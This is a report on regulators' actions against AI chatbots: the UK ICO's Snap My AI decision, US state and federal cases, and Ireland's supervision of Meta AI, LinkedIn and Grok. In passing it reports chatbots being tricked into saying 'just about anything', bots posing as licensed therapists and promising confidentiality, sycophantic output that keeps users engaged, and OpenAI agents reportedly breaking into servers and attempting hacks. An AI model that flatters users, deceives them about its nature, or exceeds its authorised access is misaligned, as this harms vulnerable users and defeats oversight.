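The ICO found that Snap had complied with Article 35 "as of 22 November 2023", the date of the fifth version of its data protection impact assessment. The ICO left open whether Snap had complied before then, although the law requires the assessment before the processing begins and My AI had been running for almost nine months. The threatened order could only require Snap to fix the problem, which it had already done. The October notice had not proposed a fine.

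The ICO also judged the assessment more on its thoroughness than its accuracy. It did not examine whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data, or whether Snap could justify keeping chats until the user deletes them or closes the account. The legal test partly explains this, because a company can meet it and still be wrong about its product. In a 2019 case on police facial recognition, the High Court held that a DPIA fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking.

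A DPIA covers more than privacy. The ICO reads the "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 as human rights in general, and the first risk listed in the fifth version of Snap's DPIA is that My AI gives biased, harmful or misleading answers. A DPIA is therefore one of the few documents in which a company has to write down how its chatbot could hurt people.

| | My AI in the UK |
|---|---|
| Harm made public | March 2023, press tests of the chatbot |
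| First formal step | 19 May 2023, information notice |
| First binding step | 19 May 2023, the same notice; no order ever applied to the chatbot |
| Final decision | 21 May 2024, published 19 June |
| Outcome after appeal | No appeal |

Stephen Almond, the ICO director who signed the decision, called the case a "warning shot for industry", and the ICO (2024) promised to keep monitoring My AI. Lawyers interpreted the case more mildly. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement* described the ICO as keeping its promise to be pro-innovation, "for now". Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons stressed how much Snap's engagement had changed the ICO's provisional views.

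Snap did make some changes for users. In May 2023 it had taken a warning against sharing sensitive information out of the notice people see when they first open My AI and put it on a support page. It revised the notice in December, after the ICO objected. By February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. Other measures in the fifth version were older, such as telling OpenAI's model that a user is under 18, which Snap had described to the ICO in July 2023.

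Almost everything the ICO knew about how that safeguard worked came from Snap and its lawyers. In the fifth DPIA, Snap relied partly on the safeguard to reduce the risk of harmful content for teenagers from high to medium. Anyone with a test account could have checked whether the model really answers a 14-year-old differently. The ICO reported no such test in its decision, and no evidence supplied by OpenAI. It had obtained the DPIA in 17 days and could judge it against a published checklist, but it had no comparable way to judge the model.

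### The American cases against My AI

US authorities took up My AI later and asked for different evidence. On 16 January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, announced that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint about the chatbot's alleged harm to young users. According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the inquiry began as a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. The agency must go through the Justice Department when it wants civil penalties or believes a company has broken a settlement, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains.

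The three Democratic commissioners voted to refer the complaint to the Justice Department, and the two Republicans did not attend the meeting. One of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become the agency's head, called the meeting "farcical" in his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges* reported his view that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. No Justice Department lawsuit had become public by early December 2026, almost two years later. The change of administration four days after the announcement probably explains much of this, but the complaint is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the case was also weak.

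Utah got further than the UK regulator. It sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025 over My AI and over addictive design, drug sales and sextortion on Snapchat. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind under the state's consumer privacy act. Investigators had subpoenaed Snap for data and opened test accounts with ages set to 13 and 15. News From The States reported that a less redacted version of the complaint quotes senior engineering managers calling the My AI rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing. Employees also warned that users could trick the chatbot "into saying just about anything".

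Snap had told the ICO that its assessment process was rigorous, but in messages quoted by Utah's lawyers, its engineers complained about testing. Both accounts could be true, since the ICO was asking about privacy paperwork, and Utah's lawyers chose which messages to quote. Still, Snap wrote its DPIA knowing that a regulator might read it, and the engineers were less likely to have had that in mind when they wrote their messages. The ICO quoted no staff messages of this kind in its decision.

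On 19 June 2025, before Utah filed its case, Snap asked a federal court to block it. Snap argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that enforcement would violate its free speech rights. The judge refused an emergency order, partly because state courts can also hear constitutional arguments. On 24 March 2026 the judge dismissed Snap's suit, ruling that a federal court must stay out while the state's case is pending (Curley, 2026, *Snap Suit Tossed For State Enforcement Action Interference*). The state case has continued, and at the end of August 2026 the Utah Attorney General's *Social media litigation* page listed no outcome.

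West Virginia filed the newest case on 5 November 2026. *West Virginia attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that most of the case concerns sextortion and that it follows the death of a 15-year-old boy. The state alleges that Snap tested My AI only briefly before giving it to minors, and that the chatbot can use a child's location even when the child has hidden it from friends. It also alleges that Snap sent children's chats to OpenAI and parts of conversations to Microsoft, although its privacy policy ruled out sharing private communications with service providers.

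Snap had described those transfers to the ICO three years earlier, and the ICO accepted the description as complete enough for a DPIA. West Virginia claims that Snap told its users something different. The state is seeking civil penalties and a permanent injunction in the case, which is a month old.

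## Ireland's regulator, Meta AI and Grok, 2024 to 2026

The Rome court that annulled the ChatGPT fine ruled that the case belonged to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which also leads most European privacy cases against large American technology companies. The DPC prefers to persuade companies to make changes before they launch a product. Since 2024 it has got Meta, LinkedIn and others to change how they train AI models on Europeans' data, without deciding whether the training is legal. Persuasion has worked less well with X. The DPC took the company to court in 2024 over its chatbot Grok and has since opened two formal inquiries. No decision in either inquiry had become public by early December 2026.

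### Why Ireland, and with what powers

Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok, LinkedIn and X run their European business from Ireland, and OpenAI joined them in early 2024. This makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead supervisory authority under the GDPR.

If the DPC rejects another national authority's reasoned objection to a draft decision, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Board can also order the DPC to investigate further questions. The DPC had sued to stop the Board from doing this in cases about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

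The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is a small office for this job. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its staff at 295 and its budget at €29 million. The same staff also deal with cameras in Irish schools and patient files in Irish hospitals, and the office received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before.

The DPC works mainly through voluntary supervision and inquiries. Under voluntary supervision, a company tells the DPC about a planned product, or the DPC approaches the company first. The DPC then reads the company's risk assessments and recommends changes. The company does not have to follow the advice, but it knows that the DPC can open an inquiry. In 2025 the DPC had 352 such dealings with technology companies and started 200 of them.

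A formal inquiry under Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 is slower. The DPC questions the company, may inspect its offices, and writes a draft decision for the other authorities. An Irish court has to confirm any fine before the company must pay it. In an emergency, the DPC can skip most of these steps and ask the High Court, under section 134 of the Act, to stop a company from using personal data. It first used this power in the Grok case of August 2024.

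### Supervising 180 AI products

The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, covers five years of its AI supervision. The DPC describes its method as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", a voluntary arrangement that lets it influence a product's design before the company uses anyone's data. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with about 180 AI products and services. A deputy commissioner told a Dublin conference that by May 2026 AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that AI-related contact, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

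The most common problem was poor explanation. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the supervision unit's decisions involved transparency. Some notices were hard to find, and others were attached to features that the people affected never used. Some companies deliberately withheld information, for example because criminals who learn how a fraud detector works may be able to evade it. The DPC replied that telling people afterwards does not make up for failing to tell them before.

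It also often questioned whether legitimate interest, the legal basis that OpenAI chose in Italy, covered AI training. Other recurring problems were collecting more data than necessary and protecting children too little.

The DPC argues that supervision reduces risk before anyone is harmed, because a company can still change a design before launch. In announcing the report, the DPC (2026) called early engagement "the most effective path" to responsible innovation. Most of its AI engagements ended in recommendations. The unit that supervised the companies also gathered the evidence for the report, so the DPC's claim needs checking against individual cases.

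According to the annual report, LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to train its own generative models on European members' data from early November. After the DPC objected, LinkedIn narrowed the data to fewer types and a shorter period, strengthened the protection for under-18s, and added filters to keep out sensitive material such as posts in trade union groups. These changes affected what went into the model, which is more than the Garante got from OpenAI in 2023.

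The other case concerned ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing flights or booking a restaurant table. OpenAI told the DPC about it in February 2025. The DPC read OpenAI's DPIA and asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind the product to see the safeguards OpenAI had described. That is closer to testing a model than anything in the published British decision on Snap. But the DPC lists only changes to wording: a rewritten help page, a link to it, and notices reminding users to monitor the agent. The safeguards may already have been good enough, or the DPC's staff may have been unable to judge them from a demonstration that OpenAI ran. The annual report contains no assessment of the safeguards. OpenAI launched the agent in the EU in July 2025.

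### Meta's European posts

Meta AI is Meta's assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train the assistant's underlying model on public posts by adults in the EU (Kroet, 2025). Users could opt out until 26 June. Meta paused the plan at the DPC's request, and the DPC welcomed the pause on 14 June. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had supported the request, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*.

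The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. In December 2024 the Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model, depending on the facts. Meta sent the DPC new documents in February 2025 and planned to start training on 27 May, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. The pause had lasted just over eleven months.

During the pause, Meta notified users again, gave them more time to object and simplified the objection form, which now worked inside the apps and in every European country. It also added measures to remove identifying details and to filter the training data and the model's answers. But it still planned to use the public posts of every adult who did not object, and to leave out private posts.

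A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia went to court to stop the training. On 23 May 2025, four days before the planned start, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused its request. After a summary examination, the judges found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. They noted that the Irish regulator, which had chosen not to act against Meta, took the same view.

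The DPC stresses that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's training, and it uses the same words about LinkedIn. The German judges nevertheless treated the DPC's decision not to act as a point in Meta's favour. A regulator that supervises without ruling can therefore help a company in court with a view that it never reasoned out or published. This is a drawback of the method, because nobody can appeal when there is no ruling.

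The DPC's follow-up was also loose. In May 2025 it required Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked, and expected the report in October (*DPC statement on Meta AI*). In its annual report, published the following June, the DPC described Meta's report as due once the company had completed a training run on European data, and gave no date. The DPC did better when Meta began using facial recognition to catch fraudulent advertisements that feature celebrities. It required a similar report, received it in August 2025 and passed it to other European authorities.

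### Grok in the High Court

X also shared its DPIA and legitimate-interest analysis with the DPC while developing Grok, before the 2024 dispute, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*. On 7 May 2024, X began training on the public posts of European users. It did not offer them an opt-out until 16 July, and not everyone had it at first.

The DPC applied to the High Court for an urgent order, and X promised the court that it would suspend its use of the posts. The DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) announced the promise on 8 August. The DPC later dated its application to the same day, but The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reported that the DPC had gone to court days earlier. By either account, X made the promise within days of the application, 93 days after it had started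 using the posts.

On 4 September X made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case (DPC, 2024). The Journal reported that X undertook to delete, and not use, the posts it had collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August. Breaking a promise to a court can be contempt, so this bound X in a way that a recommendation could not. But it covered only twelve weeks of posts, and the reported terms did not cover any model that X had already trained on them.

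The court never decided whether X may train Grok on what Europeans write, and the question came back seven months later.

### Two inquiries and a request

In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had a legal basis for training Grok on European users' public posts, and whether it had told them about it clearly enough. X answered several rounds of questions, and the DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year. By early December 2026 the inquiry had lasted about twenty months.

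The second inquiry followed the scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real people, including children. The DPC notified X on 16 February 2026 and announced the inquiry the next day, three weeks after the European Commission had opened its own case. The DPC had been in contact with X since the first press reports some weeks earlier (DPC, 2026). It is examining whether X had a legal basis for using people's data in this way, built privacy into the design, and wrote the DPIA that the law requires.

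The DPIA may be the easiest point to settle, because the regulator can check whether the company has one dated before the launch. The Garante used such dates against OpenAI. Proving that an image function was badly designed takes more technical work.

The newest dispute is about Grok Bot, X's AI agent. An agent with access to someone's email or messages also sees what other people wrote, and they have usually never heard of the agent. In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training its models on information about third parties that Grok Bot had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this training, according to a POLITICO report relayed by EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Gerke writes in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that the Irish regulator stopped the training, but EconoTimes describes a request, which X could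 have refused.

On 4 December the DPC's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced similar results with other companies. Several had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could access, and they committed not to. The DPC said clearly that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, but it has never taken a clear legal position on training on public posts. It also obtained promises from several companies about health data and other sensitive information, though those talks continue. The DPC has not named the companies or published the commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep them.

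| | Harm made public | First formal step | First binding step | Final decision | Outcome after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI training | March 2024, as a plan | None; request to pause by June 2024 | None | None | No appeal |
| Grok training, court case | July 2024 | 8 August 2024, by the DPC's dating | 8 August 2024, promise to the court | 4 September 2024, case struck out | No appeal |
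| Grok training, inquiry | July 2024 | April 2025 | None public | None public | |
| Grok's sexualised images | Around the start of 2026 | 16 February 2026 | None public | None public | |
| Grok Bot | November 2026 | None; request | None | None | |

### Is quiet supervision faster?

The DPC is right that supervision is faster than a formal inquiry. Meta paused about three months after supervision began, before it had trained on European posts, and LinkedIn changed its plan in under eight months. Formal inquiries take years. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its use of location data, after an inquiry that began in 2020 (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026). Some complaints dated from 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026).

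The comparison makes supervision look better than it is, though, because an inquiry has to establish facts, hear the company's defence and survive a court challenge, while supervision can end when the company rewrites a notice. The companies also differ. Meta, LinkedIn and OpenAI came to the DPC before launching their products in Europe, and a delay would have hurt them, so they had a reason to listen. X had already used the posts, and later the Grok Bot data, by the time the DPC objected. Supervision seems to work well with companies that wait for an answer, which are probably the ones that need it least.

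The DPC got its quickest binding result by going to the High Court. X had been in contact with the DPC for months without fixing the problem, but gave way within days of the court application. The section 134 power is a third option that deserves more attention in the debate between quiet supervision and slow punishment. The power has limits, since X's promise meant the DPC never had to prove its case. The DPC announced no such application over the sexualised images, where the harm to individuals was much more obvious.

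Neither method guarantees that the DPC gets true information. During an inquiry into its transfers of data to China, TikTok told the DPC that it did not store European users' data there and that staff in China only had remote access. In April 2025, after the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other authorities, TikTok admitted that some of the data had been stored on Chinese servers, which it had discovered in February. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million at the end of April for the remote access, opened a new inquiry into the storage in July, and inspected TikTok's offices in November. The DPC had nearly finished a major case based on false information. It depends even more on what a company chooses to disclose when supervision is voluntary.

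### Fines imposed and fines paid

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, and companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is less than 0.5% of the total. The DPC itself reported a total of €4.04 billion in fines at the end of 2025, before the Google fine.

The gap comes mostly from Irish procedure. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, which takes time even when nobody objects. The DPC fined a Dublin education board €125,000 in June 2025, and a court confirmed the unopposed fine that December. A large company can appeal and postpone payment for years. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine in November 2024. A year later the High Court was still hearing arguments about what kind of appeal the law allows and whether LinkedIn could introduce new evidence. The Irish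 Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reported in November that Google has also taken its fine to the High Court.

The companies may still have to pay most of this money, so the figure shows delay more than defeat. Irish courts do not always allow such delays. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal overturned an order that had paused one of Meta's appeals while an EU court considered a related case. An inquiry can also have effects before it ends, as when Google changed some of its practices before the DPC fined it.

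The billions in unpaid fines support the DPC's view that punishment is slow, but they also weaken supervision, which relies on the threat of punishment. A company that ignores a recommendation risks a fine that it may not have to pay for many years.

Companies can delay orders to change their conduct as well as fines, and for an AI model the orders matter more. When the DPC fined TikTok, it also ordered the company to bring its data transfers to China into line with the law within six months or stop them. TikTok argued that complying would force it to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars, and that it could not reverse the changes if it won its appeal. In November 2025 the High Court suspended the orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers and pressed for an early hearing. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the DPC's challenge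 to the suspension.

If the DPC orders X to delete or retrain a version of Grok, X could make a similar argument about the cost of training a model. A judge might well accept it, and X would probably have replaced the model before the appeal ended.

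## US state attorneys general and chatbots, 2024 to 2026

American states have no equivalent of a lead authority, so any attorney general can open a case against a technology company. Texas did this in 2024 and settled with Pieces Technologies, a maker of hospital software, which paid nothing. By June 2026 Florida had sued OpenAI, and New York had subpoenaed it on behalf of a coalition of reportedly 42 states. The states opened these cases quickly, and some companies changed their chatbots under state pressure. But only the Texas case of the three has reached a final result.

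### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces sells software that uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' conditions and draft clinical notes. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact.

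A rate below one severe error per 100,000 is hard to prove. If reviewers check a batch of summaries and find no severe errors, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three divided by the number of summaries. To support its figure, Pieces would have needed to compare about 300,000 summaries with patients' records and find no severe errors. The figure also depends on what the company counts. If it counts individual facts, and a summary contains 50 of them, one severe error per 100,000 facts means about one summary in every 2,000 has a severe error.

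Texas investigators concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. The state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act bans false and misleading claims, so Texas could act on the advertising without showing that a bad summary had injured a patient. Hogan Lovells pointed out in a note on the case that Texas could act even though the buyers were hospitals rather than members of the public.

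In late August 2024, Texas and Pieces asked a Texas court to approve an "assurance of voluntary compliance", and Texas announced the settlement on 18 September. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, sets out the terms. Pieces must clearly disclose its accuracy metrics in its marketing, along with any known or reasonably knowable harms or misuses of its products. It must not make accuracy claims it can't substantiate. The terms run until 2029, and the state will monitor the company periodically. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* adds that advertisements must define the metrics they use.

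Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, but the settlement with Pieces included none. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

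No judge tested either side's account, so Texas's settlement with Pieces is weak evidence that the advertised severe error rate was wrong. It is better evidence of what an attorney general can do without much technical knowledge, because Texas could ask the company to back up a number in its advertisement. The remedy suits the problem because a hospital that knows how Pieces defines and measures a severe error can check the claim against its own records.

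### Character.AI and Meta AI Studio

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. Two Texas families also sued the company in December. Days later, on 12 December, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced investigations of Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. Paxton relied on two recent Texas laws, one on protecting children online and one on privacy in general. Character.AI replied that it welcomed working with regulators and was about to introduce parental controls.

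Texas relied on the same law in its second inquiry as in the Pieces case. On 18 August 2025 Paxton announced civil investigative demands to Character.AI and to Meta over AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots. He alleged that the companies misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Some bots posed as licensed professionals and promised confidentiality, although the terms of service let the companies log conversations and use them for advertising.

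Both companies pointed to their disclaimers. Meta said it labels its AIs clearly and tells users that the AIs are not licensed professionals. Character.AI said every chat carries a reminder that the character is not a real person. The case therefore depends on whether a reasonable user would believe the disclaimer or the chatbot. An adult might well believe the disclaimer, but a lonely 13-year-old who hears from a "psychologist" that their conversation is private may not, so Texas has a better argument over teenagers than over adults.

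Other states joined in by sending letters. On 25 August 2025, after Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines allowed "sensual" conversations with children, 44 attorneys general warned about a dozen AI companies that they would be held responsible if they knowingly harmed children. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", asking for independent audits, procedures for reporting incidents, and a reply by 16 January 2026. That winter, attorneys general also wrote to xAI about sexualised images generated by Grok.

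Letters like these can still matter in court. In Florida, for example, the state can collect penalties only if a company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and a company that received a letter from 44 attorneys general will struggle to argue that it didn't know.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. This was a bigger product change than the Garante or the ICO obtained from OpenAI or Snap, and no regulator had ordered it. The company cited questions from regulators and press reports. It also faced several lawsuits from bereaved families, so the decision can be credited only partly to the attorneys general.

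On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, and it named the company's two founders as defendants. Kentucky alleged that the company had marketed a dangerous product to children and broken the state's consumer protection and privacy laws. Character.AI replied that safety was its highest priority and that its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s went much further than the law requires. Kentucky can still seek penalties for conduct before the ban.

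### California and Delaware, September 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because they were reviewing its plan to convert its business into a more ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and helped him plan his death. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, sent OpenAI's board a joint letter about how its products treat users, especially children. Bonta met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other senior executives that month, according to Insurance Journal. He left "encouraged" and thought OpenAI was working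 urgently. After the lawsuit, the company announced parental controls and said it was working on software to predict a user's age.

Bonta acknowledged that OpenAI had a motive beyond user safety, since it needed the two offices' approval. Both offices allowed the conversion in late October on conditions, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a model's release. Neither had to sue or prove that OpenAI had broken the law. But such opportunities are rare, because most AI companies never need an attorney general's permission. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

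### Florida's criminal inquiry

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI in a post on X on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The main reason was a mass shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Uthmeier also opened a criminal investigation later in April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

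Under Florida law, a person who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". But a chatbot isn't a person, so prosecutors would have to show that the company itself was responsible, and normally that it intended to help the crime happen. A company that failed to prevent harm may have been careless, but carelessness is mainly a matter for the civil courts.

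The criminal subpoena, as the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) describes it, was fairly modest. It demanded:

- policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on cooperation with police, from March 2024 to April 2026
- charts of OpenAI's senior management on three dates, and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT
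- everything the company had published about the shooting

The policies could show whether OpenAI had a rule for reporting threats to the police and whether it followed it. The management charts could help identify who was responsible. The third item was already public. Florida did not ask for safety tests of the models or for records of how OpenAI had trained them to respond to talk of violence, which would better show what the company knew about the risk.

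### Florida's civil suit

On 1 June 2026, 53 days after announcing its first inquiry, Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally in a state court in Highlands County. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts. Four rest on the state's consumer law, which has three main routes to liability. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, two forms of product liability, fraud and public nuisance.

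| Ground | What Florida must show | Part of its argument |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | OpenAI advertised ChatGPT for health questions and running a farm without mentioning that it makes mistakes |
| Unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
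| Unconscionability | No meaningful choice for one side, and terms that unreasonably favour the other | Users, including children, must accept OpenAI's terms as they are |

Florida also argues that ChatGPT deceives people by using "I" and emotional language, which make it seem to have human characteristics. If a court accepted this, nearly every chatbot on the market would be at risk.

The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of one million users, the maximum would be $10 billion, though a judge is unlikely to impose a penalty that large.

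In its complaint against OpenAI, Florida claims direct knowledge only of the company's public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for allegations that a party believes but can't yet confirm. Its sources include *The New Yorker*, *Ars Technica* and a study by European broadcasters that found errors in about 45% of the answers that several AI assistants, including ChatGPT, gave to news questions. Florida will need internal documents to prove its allegation that Altman pushed the model GPT-4o to release without enough safety review, and the lawsuit lets it demand them from OpenAI before trial. Three of the nine lawyers named at the end of the complaint are outside counsel from Keller Postman, a private firm.

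OpenAI denied the claims and listed its age-prediction tools, tighter limits for minors and parental controls, according to RTTNews' *Florida takes legal action against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. It has also said it cooperated with the police over the Florida State University shooting and a second shooting.

OpenAI then moved the case to federal court, arguing that Florida's claim about children's data depended on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires parental consent for collecting data from children under 13. On 10 July Florida asked the federal court to return the case to state court. It said that it was citing COPPA only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law, and that it had disclaimed any federal claim, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's reported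 on 10 September that the judge had sent the case back to Highlands County, after a dispute over jurisdiction that took up most of the summer.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the trial. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from under-13s without parental consent, and stop overstating the chatbot's safety and accuracy. ChatGPT would have to drop its human-like manner and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The order would also bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

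The last request would extend a consumer law case to frontier systems. Florida supported it by citing the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. It also argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

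The requests about minors and advertising fit the consumer law much better than this request does. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has not misled ChatGPT users in Florida. A county judge would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail and supervise development in California. A company can ask for national rules without agreeing to an order from a single state.

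### The subpoena for 42 states

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026, five days after the company revealed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026), the states wanted documents on:

- advertising
- how OpenAI keeps users engaged and coming back
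- consumer and health data
- activities involving minors and older people
- deep learning models, the technology behind ChatGPT
- sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear
- internal company policies

The figure of 42 comes from press reports, including *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and had received no replies when it published its story. The states have not published a list of participating states. The December letter also had 42 signatures and concerned sycophancy, so the subpoena may have grown out of it.

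This subpoena covers more of what matters about a model than Florida's did. Its most promising part is the combination of engagement and sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. If internal documents showed that the company knew agreeable answers kept people chatting, and weighed that against the danger to vulnerable users, the states would have evidence of both knowledge and motive, which would be much stronger than a collection of disturbing transcripts.

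OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively". By early December 2026 neither side had disclosed what the company had handed over, and no court dispute over the subpoena was publicly known. OpenAI may be cooperating, or lawyers may still be negotiating over the scope, which often takes months with a request this broad. The states also need people who can interpret documents about deep learning models, and they have not said who will do this.

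| | Harm made public | First formal step | First binding step | Final decision | Outcome after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces, Texas | 18 September 2024, with the settlement | Investigation, date not public | Settlement, on court approval | The same settlement | No appeal |
| Character.AI, Texas | October 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 18 August 2025, demands for information | None public | |
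| Meta AI Studio, Texas | August 2025 | 18 August 2025 | 18 August 2025, demands for information | None public | |
| Character.AI, Kentucky | October 2024 | 8 January 2026, lawsuit | None public | None public | |
| OpenAI, Florida | By April 2026 | 9 April 2026 | April 2026, criminal subpoena | None public | |
| OpenAI, 42 states | August 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026, subpoena | None public | |

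The letter from California and Delaware came only a few weeks after the Raine family's lawsuit, and the coalition's subpoena came almost ten months after it. Most of the binding steps in the table required companies to produce information rather than change a chatbot.

### What consumer law can reach

Texas acted without waiting for legislators to define a hallucination, and Florida's law covers "any good or service". The wording is broad because legislators could not foresee every trick a seller might try.

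A state using consumer protection law must prove deception or unfairness. Deception is easier to prove when a company has made a specific promise, as Pieces had. "Safety is core to our mission" is vaguer, and OpenAI can say that it describes an aim. A company can also lower its risk by promising less, which protects consumers from false advertising but does not make a chatbot safer. Unfairness does not depend on promises, but a court must weigh the injury against the benefits to consumers. Hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful, so a state would struggle to prove unfairness except on narrow points such as collecting children's data.

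Free speech is the companies' most serious defence. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so a case like Pieces is fairly safe from that defence, but a case about what a chatbot told a user is more vulnerable. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Florida mother's suit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let claims about the app's design go ahead under product liability law. Character.AI agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no appeal court will review that ruling.

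OpenAI is now contesting similar points in private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360 also reported that a widow suing the company has replied that the First Amendment can't shield its conduct. If Florida's state judge agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, the two product liability counts would fail, but the consumer law counts would survive because that law also covers services.

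The federal court's decision to return Florida's case to state court settled only which court should hear it. Mealey's reported that the judge rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law takes over a subject so fully that state claims become federal ones. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides parts of Florida's claim.

Trade secrecy affects the public more than the states. When a company asks a judge to protect confidential documents, the judge usually limits who may read them but still gives the attorney general access. Researchers, parents and other regulators may then never see the evidence, particularly if the case settles.

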